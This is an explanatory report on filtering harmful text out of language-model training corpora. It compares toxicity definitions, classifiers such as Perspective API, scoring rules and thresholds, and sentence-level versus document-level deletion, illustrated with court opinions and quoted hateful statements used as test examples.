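# Filtering Training Data for Harm: What Whole-Document Toxicity Filters Miss, What They Wrongly Remove, and What Finer Methods Require

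## What it means to filter a training corpus for harm

Filtering a training corpus for harm means removing harmful text from the material a language model learns from before training starts. A language model is a program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on one. Its developers start with a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text mostly from the public web. The web contains encyclopaedia entries and recipes, but also hate speech, threats and pornography. By the time of *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), developers of most large language models filtered their training data for quality, toxicity or both.

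Toxicity has a fairly narrow meaning in this work. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual definition, as language so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that someone would probably leave the discussion. Some filters also target other content, such as sexual material or information about weapons. The common method is document filtering, which either keeps or deletes each document in full. A document is one item in the corpus, such as a web page. Critics of this method object that harmful content does not follow document boundaries.

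### How a model learns from a corpus

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then works through each document in order, and at every position it assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that did come next and computes a loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted the text:

loss = −log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

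Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual token, given everything before it. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's internal numbers in small steps over an enormous amount of text. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists a corpus of 23.8 trillion tokens for Beam, an openly released model.

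Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* that the training objective by default treats all data as equally good. If an abusive forum post contains a slur, training on it makes the model more likely to produce that slur after similar words. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) tested this effect by adding posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, to a comparatively clean web corpus. Adding more 4chan text made the output of the base model, which had only been pretrained, more toxic, although researchers could then steer the resulting models further away from toxicity.

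### The filters in use

The filters that need the least computation check only a page's web address. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a pipeline for preparing web text, rejects every page whose domain appears on the UT1 list, a public catalogue of adult, malware, phishing and similar sites. On 10,000 archive files from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, this removed 12,057 documents and 0.26 percent of the tokens. Three further stages, which search the address for bad words, removed another 3,284 documents in total. Other developers use much longer lists of bad sites, but even these miss abusive pages on respectable sites. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites one list with 4.6 million entries and another with 13 million.

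Word-list filters at least examine the text itself. The strict version, which goes back to the 2020 web corpus C4, removes any text that contains even one term from a list of mostly sexual vocabulary, regardless of context (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, 2026). A milder version, used in *From Data to Device* (2026) for a German-first phone model, drops a text only when its proportion of profane words exceeds a limit. This rule keeps a long article with one swear word, but it also keeps a threat in polite language.

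A more advanced method uses a trained classifier, a small model that has learned from labelled examples to score text for harmfulness. Developers treat text as harmful if its score is above a threshold. The pipeline in *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open multilingual model, turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content. A small network scores the embedding, and the pipeline deletes the highest-scoring 5 percent of documents in each language. Because this share is fixed, a language with few harmful documents loses the same fraction as a language with many.

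More recent pipelines use a general language model as the judge. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) used GPT-4 and a smaller model to grade text on five levels of risk, because profanity checks and address filters miss subtler harm. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for data used in later training stages, saves money by using such a judge only for borderline cases. By default, it accepts a sample when a cheap classifier's highest score is below 0.1 and rejects it when that score is above 0.5. The judge can decide the cases in between.

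The largest companies' practices are harder to establish. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) mentions "safety classifiers" that help keep harmful material out of training, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 mentions "deduplication and classification". Neither description gives a threshold or the amount of text the classifier judges at a time. *What Are They Filtering Out* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) reviews 55 technical reports and finds that such omissions are common.

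Whether a filter finds a match on a list, counts swear words or assigns a score of 0.93, it usually makes a single decision about the whole page.

### Precision and recall

A filter's precision is the share of the text it flags that is harmful, and its recall is the share of harmful text that it flags. Low precision means that much of the text the filter removes is harmless, while low recall means that much of the harmful text stays in the corpus. Raising the threshold for flagging text usually improves precision and lowers recall, so a developer has to decide which error is worse.

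Good precision is hard to reach because harmful pages are rare. Suppose a corpus has one million documents, of which 10,000 are harmful, and a classifier catches 95 percent of the harmful ones while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the rest. It flags 9,500 harmful documents and 49,500 harmless ones, so its recall is 95 percent but its precision is only about 16 percent. If half of the documents were harmful, the same classifier would have a precision of 95 percent. Developers often test classifiers on balanced sets, so the precision they report can be much higher than the precision on a real corpus. *Apertus* chose its classifier by accuracy on a set that was half toxic and half clean, which is a poor guide to how much of the 5 percent it deleted was harmless.

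The two numbers also depend on whether one counts documents or tokens. Deleting a page that is one-tenth abuse is a success when counting documents, even though nine-tenths of the deleted tokens are harmless. A document filter can therefore make no errors by its own count and still discard far more harmless text than harmful. Filtering individual tokens, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) does, avoids this waste in principle.

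### The argument against whole-document decisions

The critics' case fits into three premises and a conclusion.

1. A model learns from every token in its corpus.
2. Whether text is harmful depends on what it means, who is speaking and for what purpose, and all of these can change within one document.
3. A single decision about a document cannot express differences inside it.
4. Therefore a corpus that has passed through a document filter agrees with human values only roughly.

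This rough agreement, at the level of whole documents or surface wording, can be called the superficial alignment of a corpus. (The argument here does not depend on the separate debate about whether fine-tuning, the further training of a finished base model, changes a model only superficially.) The critics propose fine-grained alignment instead, in which developers judge and treat individual tokens, or short runs of tokens called spans, using labels that account for meaning, speaker and purpose.

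The premise about learning from every token holds for ordinary training, though developers can change the loss so that it skips chosen tokens. The premise about single decisions is true almost by definition, since one yes or no for a whole document cannot keep some passages and remove others. The argument depends mostly on the claim about meaning, speaker and purpose, which is most plainly supported by the difference between use and mention. Someone who shouts an insult at a neighbour uses it, while a court report that quotes the same words mentions it. A single article can contain the quotation, the judge's condemnation of it and a reader's comment that repeats it approvingly.

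The conclusion follows, but "roughly" is not quantified. If nearly all pages were either entirely abusive or entirely clean, one decision per page would work nearly as well as a thousand. How mixed real pages are is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between a pornography site and a discussion forum.

Anwar and colleagues make the best-known case against simple filters. They argue that the common methods are "fundamentally incapable of successfully removing all undesirable data" because they rely on hand-written rules or narrowly trained classifiers, while harm often depends on context. They accept that filtering looks like the obvious fix, since a larger dataset brings proportionally more harmful content and pretraining teaches a model to reproduce its data. But they add that simple filters remove a disproportionate amount of text from and about marginalised groups, make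 the data less diverse, and can worsen a model's performance on the language those groups use.

They propose better filters, including suitably prompted language models, and alternatives to deletion. A language model could rewrite harmful passages, though they warn that a flawed one could corrupt the data in unintended ways. Developers could also add text to offset a bias, such as passages about female doctors and male nurses. Developers have since built better filters, as the five-level grading in *Safety Pretraining* shows, so the complaint about narrow classifiers applies less to the best filters now than it did in 2024.

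Anwar and colleagues also argue that filtering has limits. Training data contains facts about genocide and slavery that developers cannot simply discard, "nor can we edit history to create as many queens as kings". This limits fine-grained methods as much as document filters. Each sentence about a king may be accurate and harmless, and the imbalance appears only across the whole corpus, so judging pages, spans or tokens one at a time will not find it.

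### Coarse units and crude labels

The word "superficial" can refer to two different faults. The unit being filtered may be too large, so that a decision about one part also applies to the rest. The label may also be too crude, which would make the decision wrong for a piece of any size. The argument in premises does not separate these faults, although they need different fixes.

If a long forum thread about motorcycle repair contains one vicious personal attack, a filter that keeps or removes whole documents must either keep the attack or lose the advice on carburettors, even if it judges the thread perfectly. Crude labels cause a different problem. In a court report that quotes a slur, a filter that deletes listed words would remove the slur, which does no harm there, and miss a threat two lines later that uses only everyday words. This filter is superficial even though it works on single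 words. A document classifier whose labels separated reporting from abuse would correctly keep the report.

Stranisci and colleagues provide evidence that crude labels remain a problem even when filters judge single sentences rather than whole documents. They ran two word lists and two classifiers over sentences from Common Crawl, then asked two linguistics students which of 500 sentences they would remove. The students would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged. In one example, automated systems flagged a reviewer's sentence that named "the African-American drag queen" among a work's most compelling characters. The researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, and the two students agreed with each other only moderately, so the figure does not estimate the filters' precision on the open web.

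*Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) uses the reverse combination. It judges whole web pages but sorts them by intent, so a page about a harmful topic gets a different label from a toxic one. Anwar and colleagues object to rules and narrow classifiers mainly because the labels these produce are crude. Sorting pages by intent partly answers that objection, but it doesn't help with the motorcycle thread.

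### The case for document filters

Document filters take little compute, which matters when there are trillions of tokens to process. Filtering by web address takes almost none. Other filters score the text with a model. In an experiment on filtering out weapons information, researchers at Anthropic scored every document in a pretraining corpus with a classifier, deleted those above a threshold and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) reports that scoring text with a model takes little compute compared with pretraining. That experiment labelled sentences, so finer filtering can also take little compute. Compute becomes a constraint when the judge is a large general model, which is why *CuratorKIT* uses its judge only for unclear samples.

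A whole-document filter also preserves the context within each document it keeps. For example, a page that quotes a racist speech and then rebuts it stays intact if the filter keeps it. If a finer filter cuts the quotation, the model trains on the rebuttal without the speech it answers.

Post-training is the later stage in which developers teach a base model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. A corpus filter does not have to be perfect if a later stage catches what it missed. Reflection AI combined automated filtering with safety post-training, and the finished Beam model refused or steered away from 88.9 percent of harmful requests while complying with 81.5 percent of harmless ones. Those results reflect the whole process, so they don't show how much the filter contributed. Some developers go further and say that safety work after pretraining gives better results than safety work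 during it, according to the full-stack survey by Wang and colleagues.

However, Anwar and colleagues cite several studies in which a small amount of further training on hostile examples undid the effects of post-training. Filtering has some of its best results in resisting this kind of reversal. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models with 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) learned from a corpus without certain hazardous technical knowledge, and the gap in their knowledge persisted through as many as 10,000 steps of training meant to fill it. Filtering whole pages suits such knowledge well because it probably sits mostly in specialised documents, whereas insults and threats can appear in the middle of any document.

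## Defining harm and scoring a document

To build a document filter, a developer has to decide what counts as harmful, how to score a whole page with a single number, and how high that score must be for the page to be removed. Most of the published argument is about the definition of harm, but the scoring rule and the threshold can affect which pages are kept just as much.

### A definition from the comment section

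Toxicity is usually defined as rude language likely to make someone leave a discussion. This definition comes from the Perspective API, a free online service that scores text. Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched it in 2017, and publishers such as the New York Times built it into their comment systems. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* also lists separate scores for insults, profanity, threats, identity attacks and sexually explicit text, but researchers mostly use only the main toxicity score.

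*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service, 29 of which used it to filter training data. Perspective's definition of toxicity has spread further than that count suggests, because other classifiers were trained on Jigsaw's labelled comments. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), NVIDIA's guide to building a pretraining corpus, describes an in-house toxicity classifier trained on 320,000 of these comments. The researchers then compared its scores with Perspective's on 50,000 web documents. A classifier whose scores closely match Perspective's has probably copied its mistakes as well as its definition. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was also trained on Jigsaw's data.

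The definition fits a comment thread, where there is a discussion to leave, much better than it fits a novel. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) notes that the books in one DeepMind corpus scored as more toxic on average than its news or Wikipedia text, which is closer to what Perspective was trained on. The books may be ruder, or the classifier may handle fiction badly, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

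The labels behind the scores also do not quite match the definition. The published definition requires a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and also likely to drive someone away. Hartmann and colleagues point out that either condition was enough under the annotators' instructions. The classifier therefore learned a broader notion of toxicity than the published one.

This may be for the best, because the part about readers leaving is doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which hiding toxic posts from people's social media feeds made them spend less time there. Toxic posts evidently hold some readers' attention, so "likely to make someone leave" is a poor test of harm. The classifier has probably learned to detect something closer to rudeness.

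### Rival definitions

*Pile of Law* (Henderson, Krass and colleagues, 2022) compares several other senses in which researchers have used "toxic." The narrowest covers intentional insults, such as identity attacks and threats. A broader one adds prejudice that the speaker may not be aware of, as in "But where are you from, originally?" Some researchers count all profanity as toxic, whatever the speaker meant.

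These definitions classify some ordinary text differently. Suppose a judge quotes a profane name that a supervisor called the plaintiff. The sentence is toxic if any profanity counts, but harmless if toxicity requires an intention to insult. The question about someone's origins contains no profanity and often no intended insult, so only the definition that includes unconscious prejudice covers it. A happy post about a football result that contains swearing is toxic only under the definition that counts any profanity.

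Which of these answers is right depends on the developer's goal, so better engineering cannot settle it. A developer who wants a model that never swears needs a different filter from a developer who wants a model that never demeans people. A page that the first developer is right to delete may be one the second should keep, so a filter's precision and recall mean little until its developer defines what it should find.

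People disagree about what is toxic even when they have the same instructions. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) gave annotators a slightly adapted version of Perspective's instructions and asked at least three of them to rate each passage written by a language model. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A classifier trained on labels like these has no single right answer to learn for many disputed passages.

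### Use and mention

Almost any definition based on harm has trouble with the difference between using an insult and mentioning it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) measured the extent of this problem in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*. They paired each hateful statement with an expert's rebuttal, which tends to repeat part of the original. For example, one statement claims that Jews are born greedy, and the reply repeats those words to trace the charge to medieval stereotypes.

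A good classifier would flag all the hateful statements and none of the replies. Perspective's main toxicity score wrongly flagged 20 percent of the replies and missed 37 percent of the hateful statements. Its insult score flagged only 4 percent of the replies but missed 61 percent of the hateful statements. The classifier from ToxiGen, a project on subtle hate against minority groups, did worse than Perspective's main score on both measures, flagging 24 percent of the replies and missing 78 percent of the hateful statements. GPT-4 did best overall, flagging 9 percent of the replies and missing 20 percent of the hateful statements. The margins of error run from about 4 to 10 percentage points, so small differences between systems mean little.

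These models are from 2024, and a current language model would probably do better. But a developer with trillions of tokens to score often uses a small classifier that needs little compute, and the results for Perspective and ToxiGen are more relevant to that case.

Gligorić and colleagues also asked the language models whether each text used or mentioned the harmful words. GPT-4 mislabeled 4.5 percent of the replies as hate or misinformation when it answered this question correctly, and 15.8 percent when it answered incorrectly. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced the errors, which suggests that better instructions can fix at least part of the problem without a new model.

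People writing online often leave out quotation marks, so a classifier has to work out from the surrounding words whether the writer endorses a phrase or is answering it. Judging smaller pieces of text may therefore not be enough to solve the problem. A document filter has the surrounding words available, even if it uses them poorly, while a filter that sees one sentence at a time may have no evidence either way.

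### How much context a filter can have

Anwar and colleagues, citing Rauh and colleagues, argue that simple filters can't remove all undesirable data because harm depends on context. Rauh and colleagues' paper is about testing what models write, but its account of context applies fairly well to training data.

Rauh and colleagues distinguish textual, application and social context. Textual context is the text around a passage. Their example is a researcher who writes, "I launched experiments with a bug in them. They should all be killed." Together the sentences are harmless, but the second on its own looks like a call for murder. Application context is what someone will use the model for. Language that would be out of place in a customer service chat may be fine in a news summary, and a model used to build a hate speech detector must be able to recognize hate speech. Social context includes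 the culture and the people involved. A slur can be acceptable among members of the group it targets, who have reclaimed it, but abusive from anyone else.

Reading more of the page helps a filter only with the textual context. During pretraining, the developer usually doesn't know all the applications, because one base model will serve many, and the page may not show who wrote it. A filter that judges single tokens lacks this information too, so some of the errors that critics blame on document filtering would remain whatever unit the filter judged.

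Rauh and colleagues also distinguish harms by who suffers them: the person a text is about, the reader, someone the text falsely appears to speak for, or society at large. Perspective defines toxicity by whether a text might make readers leave. A calm, polite article claiming that some ethnic group is unintelligent mainly harms the people it describes, and a filter built to detect rudeness toward readers is unlikely to flag it.

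### Court opinions as a test

Judges often quote racist laws and abusive language when ruling on them, so court opinions are a hard test for a filter. Henderson and colleagues collected about 256 gigabytes of English legal and administrative text from 35 sources, including court opinions, contracts and legislative records. They wanted to know what developers could learn about filtering from courts and governments, which have long argued over what to keep out of public records.

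Professional rules in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom forbid judges and lawyers to use overtly biased speech, but judges commonly spell out offensive words that appear in evidence. Henderson and colleagues propose the same distinction as a minimum standard for training data, so that developers would remove intentional derogatory use and keep quotation. They add that existing filters are not precise enough to do this.

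They add that if a model processes only 512 tokens at a time, as some did in 2022, and a quotation fills most of that space, the model learns the quoted abuse as if someone had said it directly. Current models process much longer stretches, so this matters less now.

Henderson and colleagues learned a contextual privacy rule from legal text. They trained a small model on immigration appeal decisions to predict when the court would replace a person's name with initials, and it reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 80 percent. They also tested four existing toxicity filters on US Supreme Court opinions, sentence by sentence: Perspective, Detoxify, ToxiGen's classifier and profanity-check, an open-source tool that detects swearing.

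They give scores for quotations from three cases. *Loving v. Virginia* (1967) struck down bans on interracial marriage, and *Hunter v. Erickson* (1969) struck down a city rule that obstructed fair-housing laws. *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857) held that Black Americans could not be citizens.

| Quotation | profanity-check | Perspective | Detoxify | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hunter*: discrimination is not something the majority has to be shielded from | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
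| *Loving*: the Virginia law that made interracial marriage a felony | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| *Dred Scott*: a free descendant of enslaved Africans is not a citizen | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

All four filters rate the *Loving* quotation as more toxic than the *Dred Scott* one. A high score for the *Loving* quotation is defensible because the Virginia statute it recites is racist. The passage is acceptable because the Court then strikes the statute down, which a score for one sentence can't reflect. The *Dred Scott* sentence states the Court's own ruling, but in formal nineteenth-century language that was probably rare in the filters' training data.

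The filters also disagree with each other a great deal. Henderson and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement is important when few sentences are toxic. If two filters each flag a random 1 percent of sentences, they agree on about 98 percent of all sentences because both leave most unflagged, but kappa is zero. For profanity-check and Perspective, kappa was very low on the oldest opinions and rose for more recent ones. Old-fashioned language explains some of the disagreement, but the filters also define toxicity differently. In civil rights cases, the share of sentences that filters marked as toxic jumped between 1950 and 1970, when the Court was dismantling legal segregation, though the size of the jump depends on the filter. Henderson and colleagues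 think many of these opinions quoted racist laws before striking them down.

The scores don't establish their conclusion that document-level filtering could easily delete *Hunter* and *Loving* while keeping *Dred Scott*, because each score is for a single sentence and an opinion contains many. Only ToxiGen's classifier gives the *Hunter* sentence a high score. The other three score it at 0.05 or below, so that sentence would not lead most of these filters to delete the case. The contrast between *Loving* and *Dred Scott* is better supported. At a threshold of 0.5, profanity-check and Detoxify would flag only the *Loving* quotation, ToxiGen's classifier would flag both, and Perspective's score for *Dred Scott* is exactly 0.5. But *Dred Scott* also contains the statement that Black people "had no rights which the white man was bound to respect," which might well score higher than the sentence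 in the table.

In another experiment, Henderson and colleagues took the 5,000 sentences that ToxiGen's classifier rated most toxic and rescored each one together with the two sentences before it and the two after. The score fell by 55 to 57 percentage points on average, which makes the claim about whole documents look even weaker.

Some of that fall comes from how they chose the sentences. They picked those with the highest scores, and almost any change to a text with an extreme score will tend to lower it. In their examples, context sometimes corrected a mistake. The score for an inoffensive passage about public aid to religious schools fell from 0.77 to 0.01, and the score for a passage from *Loving* that quotes Virginia's law also improved, falling from 0.82 to 0.40. But the score for a passage disparaging Chinese people, from an 1896 dissent against segregation, fell from 0.78 to 0.03,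 even though the judge was expressing his own view. The classifier seems to respond to the proportion of offensive text at least as much as to what the added sentences mean.

If four extra sentences have this effect, a classifier that scores a long opinion as a whole would probably keep *Loving*, *Hunter* and *Dred Scott*. A filter that deletes an opinion because of its worst sentence would give very different results. Henderson and colleagues ranked the sentences of *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against segregated schools, by their Perspective scores, and the sentence at the 97.5th percentile scored 0.535. At a threshold of 0.5, a worst-sentence rule would therefore delete *Brown*, and quite possibly *Dred Scott* too.

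### From sentences to a page

The simplest method is to send the classifier the whole page and use the score it returns. But classifiers often have a length limit that users don't always know about. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each input, and its published documentation doesn't mention this. A developer who submitted an entire court opinion would get a score for roughly the first paragraph.

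The alternative is to score each sentence and combine the results. Two obvious ways are to take the mean or to take the maximum:

mean score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

maximum score = the largest of s₁, s₂, …, sₙ

In a hypothetical document of 100 sentences, one is a threat that scores 0.95 and the other 99 score 0.02. The mean is (0.95 + 99 × 0.02) / 100, or about 0.029, while the maximum is 0.95. At any ordinary threshold, a filter that uses the mean keeps this document, while one that uses the maximum removes it. The document would need 52 sentences that score as high as the threat for its mean to reach 0.5, and nine to reach even a strict threshold of 0.1.

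The mean rule therefore catches pages that are abusive throughout but misses isolated abuse, however severe. Adding harmless text also lowers an abusive document's score, so the same threat would have almost no effect on the score of a 1,000-sentence document.

The maximum rule catches the threat, but it gives the classifier 100 chances to make a mistake. If the classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless sentences and its errors are independent, a harmless document of 100 sentences has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, chance of passing without a false alarm. The maximum rule would delete the other 63 percent of such documents. It would delete about 10 percent of harmless documents with 10 sentences and over 99 percent of those with 500. To limit the loss to 1 percent of harmless 100-sentence documents, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in every 10,000 harmless sentences.

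Real errors are correlated. A classifier that wrongly flags a medical term will do so every time the term appears in an article. False alarms are therefore concentrated in fewer documents, so the true loss is probably below 63 percent, but it falls mostly on particular subjects.

*What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an analysis of ten large corpora, counted a document as toxic if it contained at least one toxic sentence. By that measure, 5.75 percent of the documents in C4 were toxic. Welbl and colleagues reported 0.6 percent for the same corpus, counting documents with a Perspective score of at least 0.5. The two estimates used different classifiers, so the nearly tenfold gap can't be attributed to the scoring rule alone. Still, the reported share of a corpus that is toxic is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers counted.

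A developer can also count flagged sentences and delete a document only when it has, say, five or more. With the same 1 percent error rate and independent errors, this would remove about 0.3 percent of harmless 100-sentence documents instead of 63 percent. But it would also keep every document with four threats or fewer. No way of combining the scores avoids this trade-off, because the developer still has to keep or delete the whole document, even when only some of its sentences are harmful.

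### Setting the threshold

Once each document has a score, the developer picks the threshold. Welbl and colleagues, for example, tried values from 0.05 to 0.2. They describe Perspective's scores as calibrated probabilities, which would mean that a text scored 0.9 has a 90 percent chance of being toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half clean, which no real corpus resembles.

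Even if the scores are accurate for such a balanced set, they need a correction before they apply to the web. If a share π of the corpus is toxic, a document with score s is toxic with probability

πs / (πs + (1 − π)(1 − s))

If π is 0.6 percent, the figure for C4, a document with a score of 0.9 has only about a 5 percent chance of being toxic. The chance rises to about 37 percent at a score of 0.99 and reaches 50 percent only at 0.994. The calculation is idealised, since the 0.6 percent is itself a classifier's estimate, but it shows why a cut-off that sounds very cautious can still remove mostly harmless pages.

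The next table applies the same prevalence to a corpus of one million documents, of which 6,000 are toxic. The error rates are illustrative. In the middle row, the filter catches 80 percent of the toxic documents and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. The other rows show how a higher or lower threshold might change these rates.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Toxic documents caught | Toxic documents missed | Harmless documents removed | Precision |
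|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 0.2% | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1,988 | 60% |
| Middle | 80% | 2% | 4,800 | 1,200 | 19,880 | 19% |
| Low | 95% | 10% | 5,700 | 300 | 99,400 | 5% |

At the middle threshold, the filter removes about four harmless documents for every toxic one. The 19,880 harmless documents removed are only 2 percent of the harmless material, and a developer with plenty of text may not miss them. Losing them will hardly change the model if they are a random sample of the web, but it may make the model a good deal worse at a particular subject if they include most of the corpus's writing on it.

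Each lowering of the threshold also removes more harmless documents for each extra toxic one it catches, which the average doesn't show. Going from the high threshold to the middle one catches another 1,800 toxic documents and removes another 17,892 harmless ones, or about ten for each toxic one. Going from the middle to the low threshold catches 900 more toxic documents and removes 79,520 more harmless ones, or about 88 for each. A developer who thinks that one toxic document does as much damage as the loss of 20 harmless ones should therefore use the middle threshold.

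Only a much better classifier would ease the choice. To reach 90 percent precision while catching 80 percent of the toxic documents, the filter in this example could wrongly flag only about 530 of the 994,000 harmless ones, a false positive rate of roughly 0.05 percent, compared with 2 percent in the middle row.

A threshold also applies only to one version of one classifier. Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without publishing version numbers or a full record of changes. Hartmann and colleagues describe researchers using a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of 100,000 text fragments. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49 percent. Two people who filtered the same corpus at 0.5, one before the change and one after, would have kept different documents, even though their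 reports would describe the same method.

Soon nobody will be able to repeat either filter, because Jigsaw is shutting down Perspective. The service is still running as of early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as its last day. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to compare a new classifier with Perspective, but not to score a new corpus.

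The replacements have their own problems. Detoxify keeps Jigsaw's notion of toxicity and, according to its documentation, scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two openly available safety models, instead classify text using a written policy. A developer can use the policy to choose between the rival definitions, and could instruct the model not to flag quoted material. But the developer's wording then becomes the definition, so outsiders can't judge the filter unless they can see that wording.

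### Removing sentences instead of pages

A filter that scores sentences can delete the offending ones and keep the rest of the page, without combining the scores. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open English corpus of three trillion tokens, did this with its web text from Common Crawl. The researchers trained two small classifiers on Jigsaw's comments, one for hate and one for sexual or otherwise explicit material, and removed every sentence that scored above a threshold.

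In the invented document with one threat, this method removes the threat and keeps the other 99 sentences. False alarms also do much less damage, because each one removes a sentence instead of the whole document. At the same 1 percent error rate, a harmless document of 100 sentences loses one on average. The chance of a false alarm hasn't changed, so about 63 percent of such documents would still lose at least one sentence.

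*Dolma* compared two thresholds. At 0.4 the classifiers removed between 5.5 and 7.3 percent of the content, and at 0.0004 they removed between 29.1 and 34.9 percent. Most sentences scored close to 0 or 1, so *Dolma* chose 0.0004 to catch anything even slightly suspect.

Small models trained on the more heavily filtered text generally did better on standard benchmarks. The researchers still used 0.4 for the corpus, because the stricter setting would have left too few tokens. Their filters for quality, harm and duplicates mostly removed different text, so each filter shrank the corpus further.

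Deleting a third of the text probably improved the benchmark results because the very low threshold also removed a lot of badly written or informal text. It seems unlikely that removing toxicity explains the improvement, since a score of 0.001 means a sentence is almost certainly harmless according to the classifiers. The benchmarks tested general ability, so they don't show whether the models became less toxic.

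Sentence filtering falls between page filtering and token filtering, and its only improvement over page filtering is the smaller unit. The *Dolma* classifiers score each sentence without the ones around it, so they could easily cut "They should all be killed" from the note about buggy experiments. They may also miss a threat spread over several polite sentences, because no single sentence scores high enough to be removed.

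Developers also partly decide what counts as a document. For the Reddit part of the corpus, the *Dolma* researchers tried joining comments into full or partial threads and treating every post and comment as a separate document. Models trained on the separate comments did better on the benchmarks, so the researchers kept them separate. If the motorcycle repair thread were on Reddit, a whole-document filter that treats comments separately could remove the personal attack and keep the advice on carburettors. But it would score every reply without the comment it answers.

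## Finding the harmful text that the filter leaves in

A developer can check what a filter deleted by reading a sample of it. Finding the harmful text it missed is harder because that text is scattered through everything the filter kept, nearly all of which is harmless, so it helps to know what a filter is likely to miss. This includes politely worded prejudice, harmful passages deep inside long pages, and text from a language or period the classifier wasn't trained on. A filter can also miss harm that has nothing to do with rudeness, or that shows only when several passages are read together.

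### Prejudice without rude words

In *ToxiGen* (2022), Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues used GPT-3 to write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups. About half are hateful, but 98.2 percent of all the statements contain no slur or swear word. One is the claim that the members of a group have been "bred to be good at sports and entertainment".

For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues ran these statements through five commercial moderation services in 2024. Perspective missed 75.4 percent of the hateful ones, but only 20.9 percent on Civil Comments, a set of longer and more explicit comments by real people. OpenAI's service did better on the polite statements but still missed 33.2 percent of the hateful ones.

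Part of the problem is the threshold. Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was 0.83, meaning a random hateful statement outscored a random harmless one 83 percent of the time. At the threshold used, it wrongly flagged only 1.2 percent of the harmless statements, so a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful ones, though it would also have flagged more harmless ones.

More suitable training data also helps, though the gain is smaller on human-written text. Hartvigsen and colleagues fine-tuned HateBERT, an open hate speech classifier, on their GPT-3-generated statements, and its AUC on a held-out set of these statements rose from 0.57 to 0.96. On three collections of human-written text, its AUC rose from 0.47–0.60 to 0.66–0.71, probably because the classifier had learned to recognize GPT-3's style as well as prejudice.

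General language models can also judge whether text is harmful. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) tested three small ones on tweets in which most of the hate is implicit. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, found 89 percent of the hateful tweets, but it flagged 71 percent of all tweets when only 38 percent were hateful. Qwen 2.5 flagged far fewer tweets and found 70.5 percent of the hateful ones. GPT-4o, a larger model, often misread hate expressed through metaphor in work cited by *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026). Current models are much better than GPT-4o, so the best of them probably make fewer such mistakes.

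### Filtering by likelihood

An early attempt to catch what word lists miss came from Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*. They wrote trigger phrases, which are short statements of the views they wanted to remove, on themes such as racism and jingoism. A language model trained on unfiltered web text then computed how probable each phrase would be as a continuation of each page:

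score of document d = the largest value of log p(t | d) over all trigger phrases t

A racist phrase is a more plausible continuation of a white supremacist argument than of a recipe, even if the argument contains no slurs. Ngo and colleagues first applied a word list, then used a language model to compute the log-likelihood of such phrases following each page. They deleted the pages that scored above −4.0, which shrank the corpus by 3.7 percent. Perspective would have caught fewer than half of the pages this method removed.

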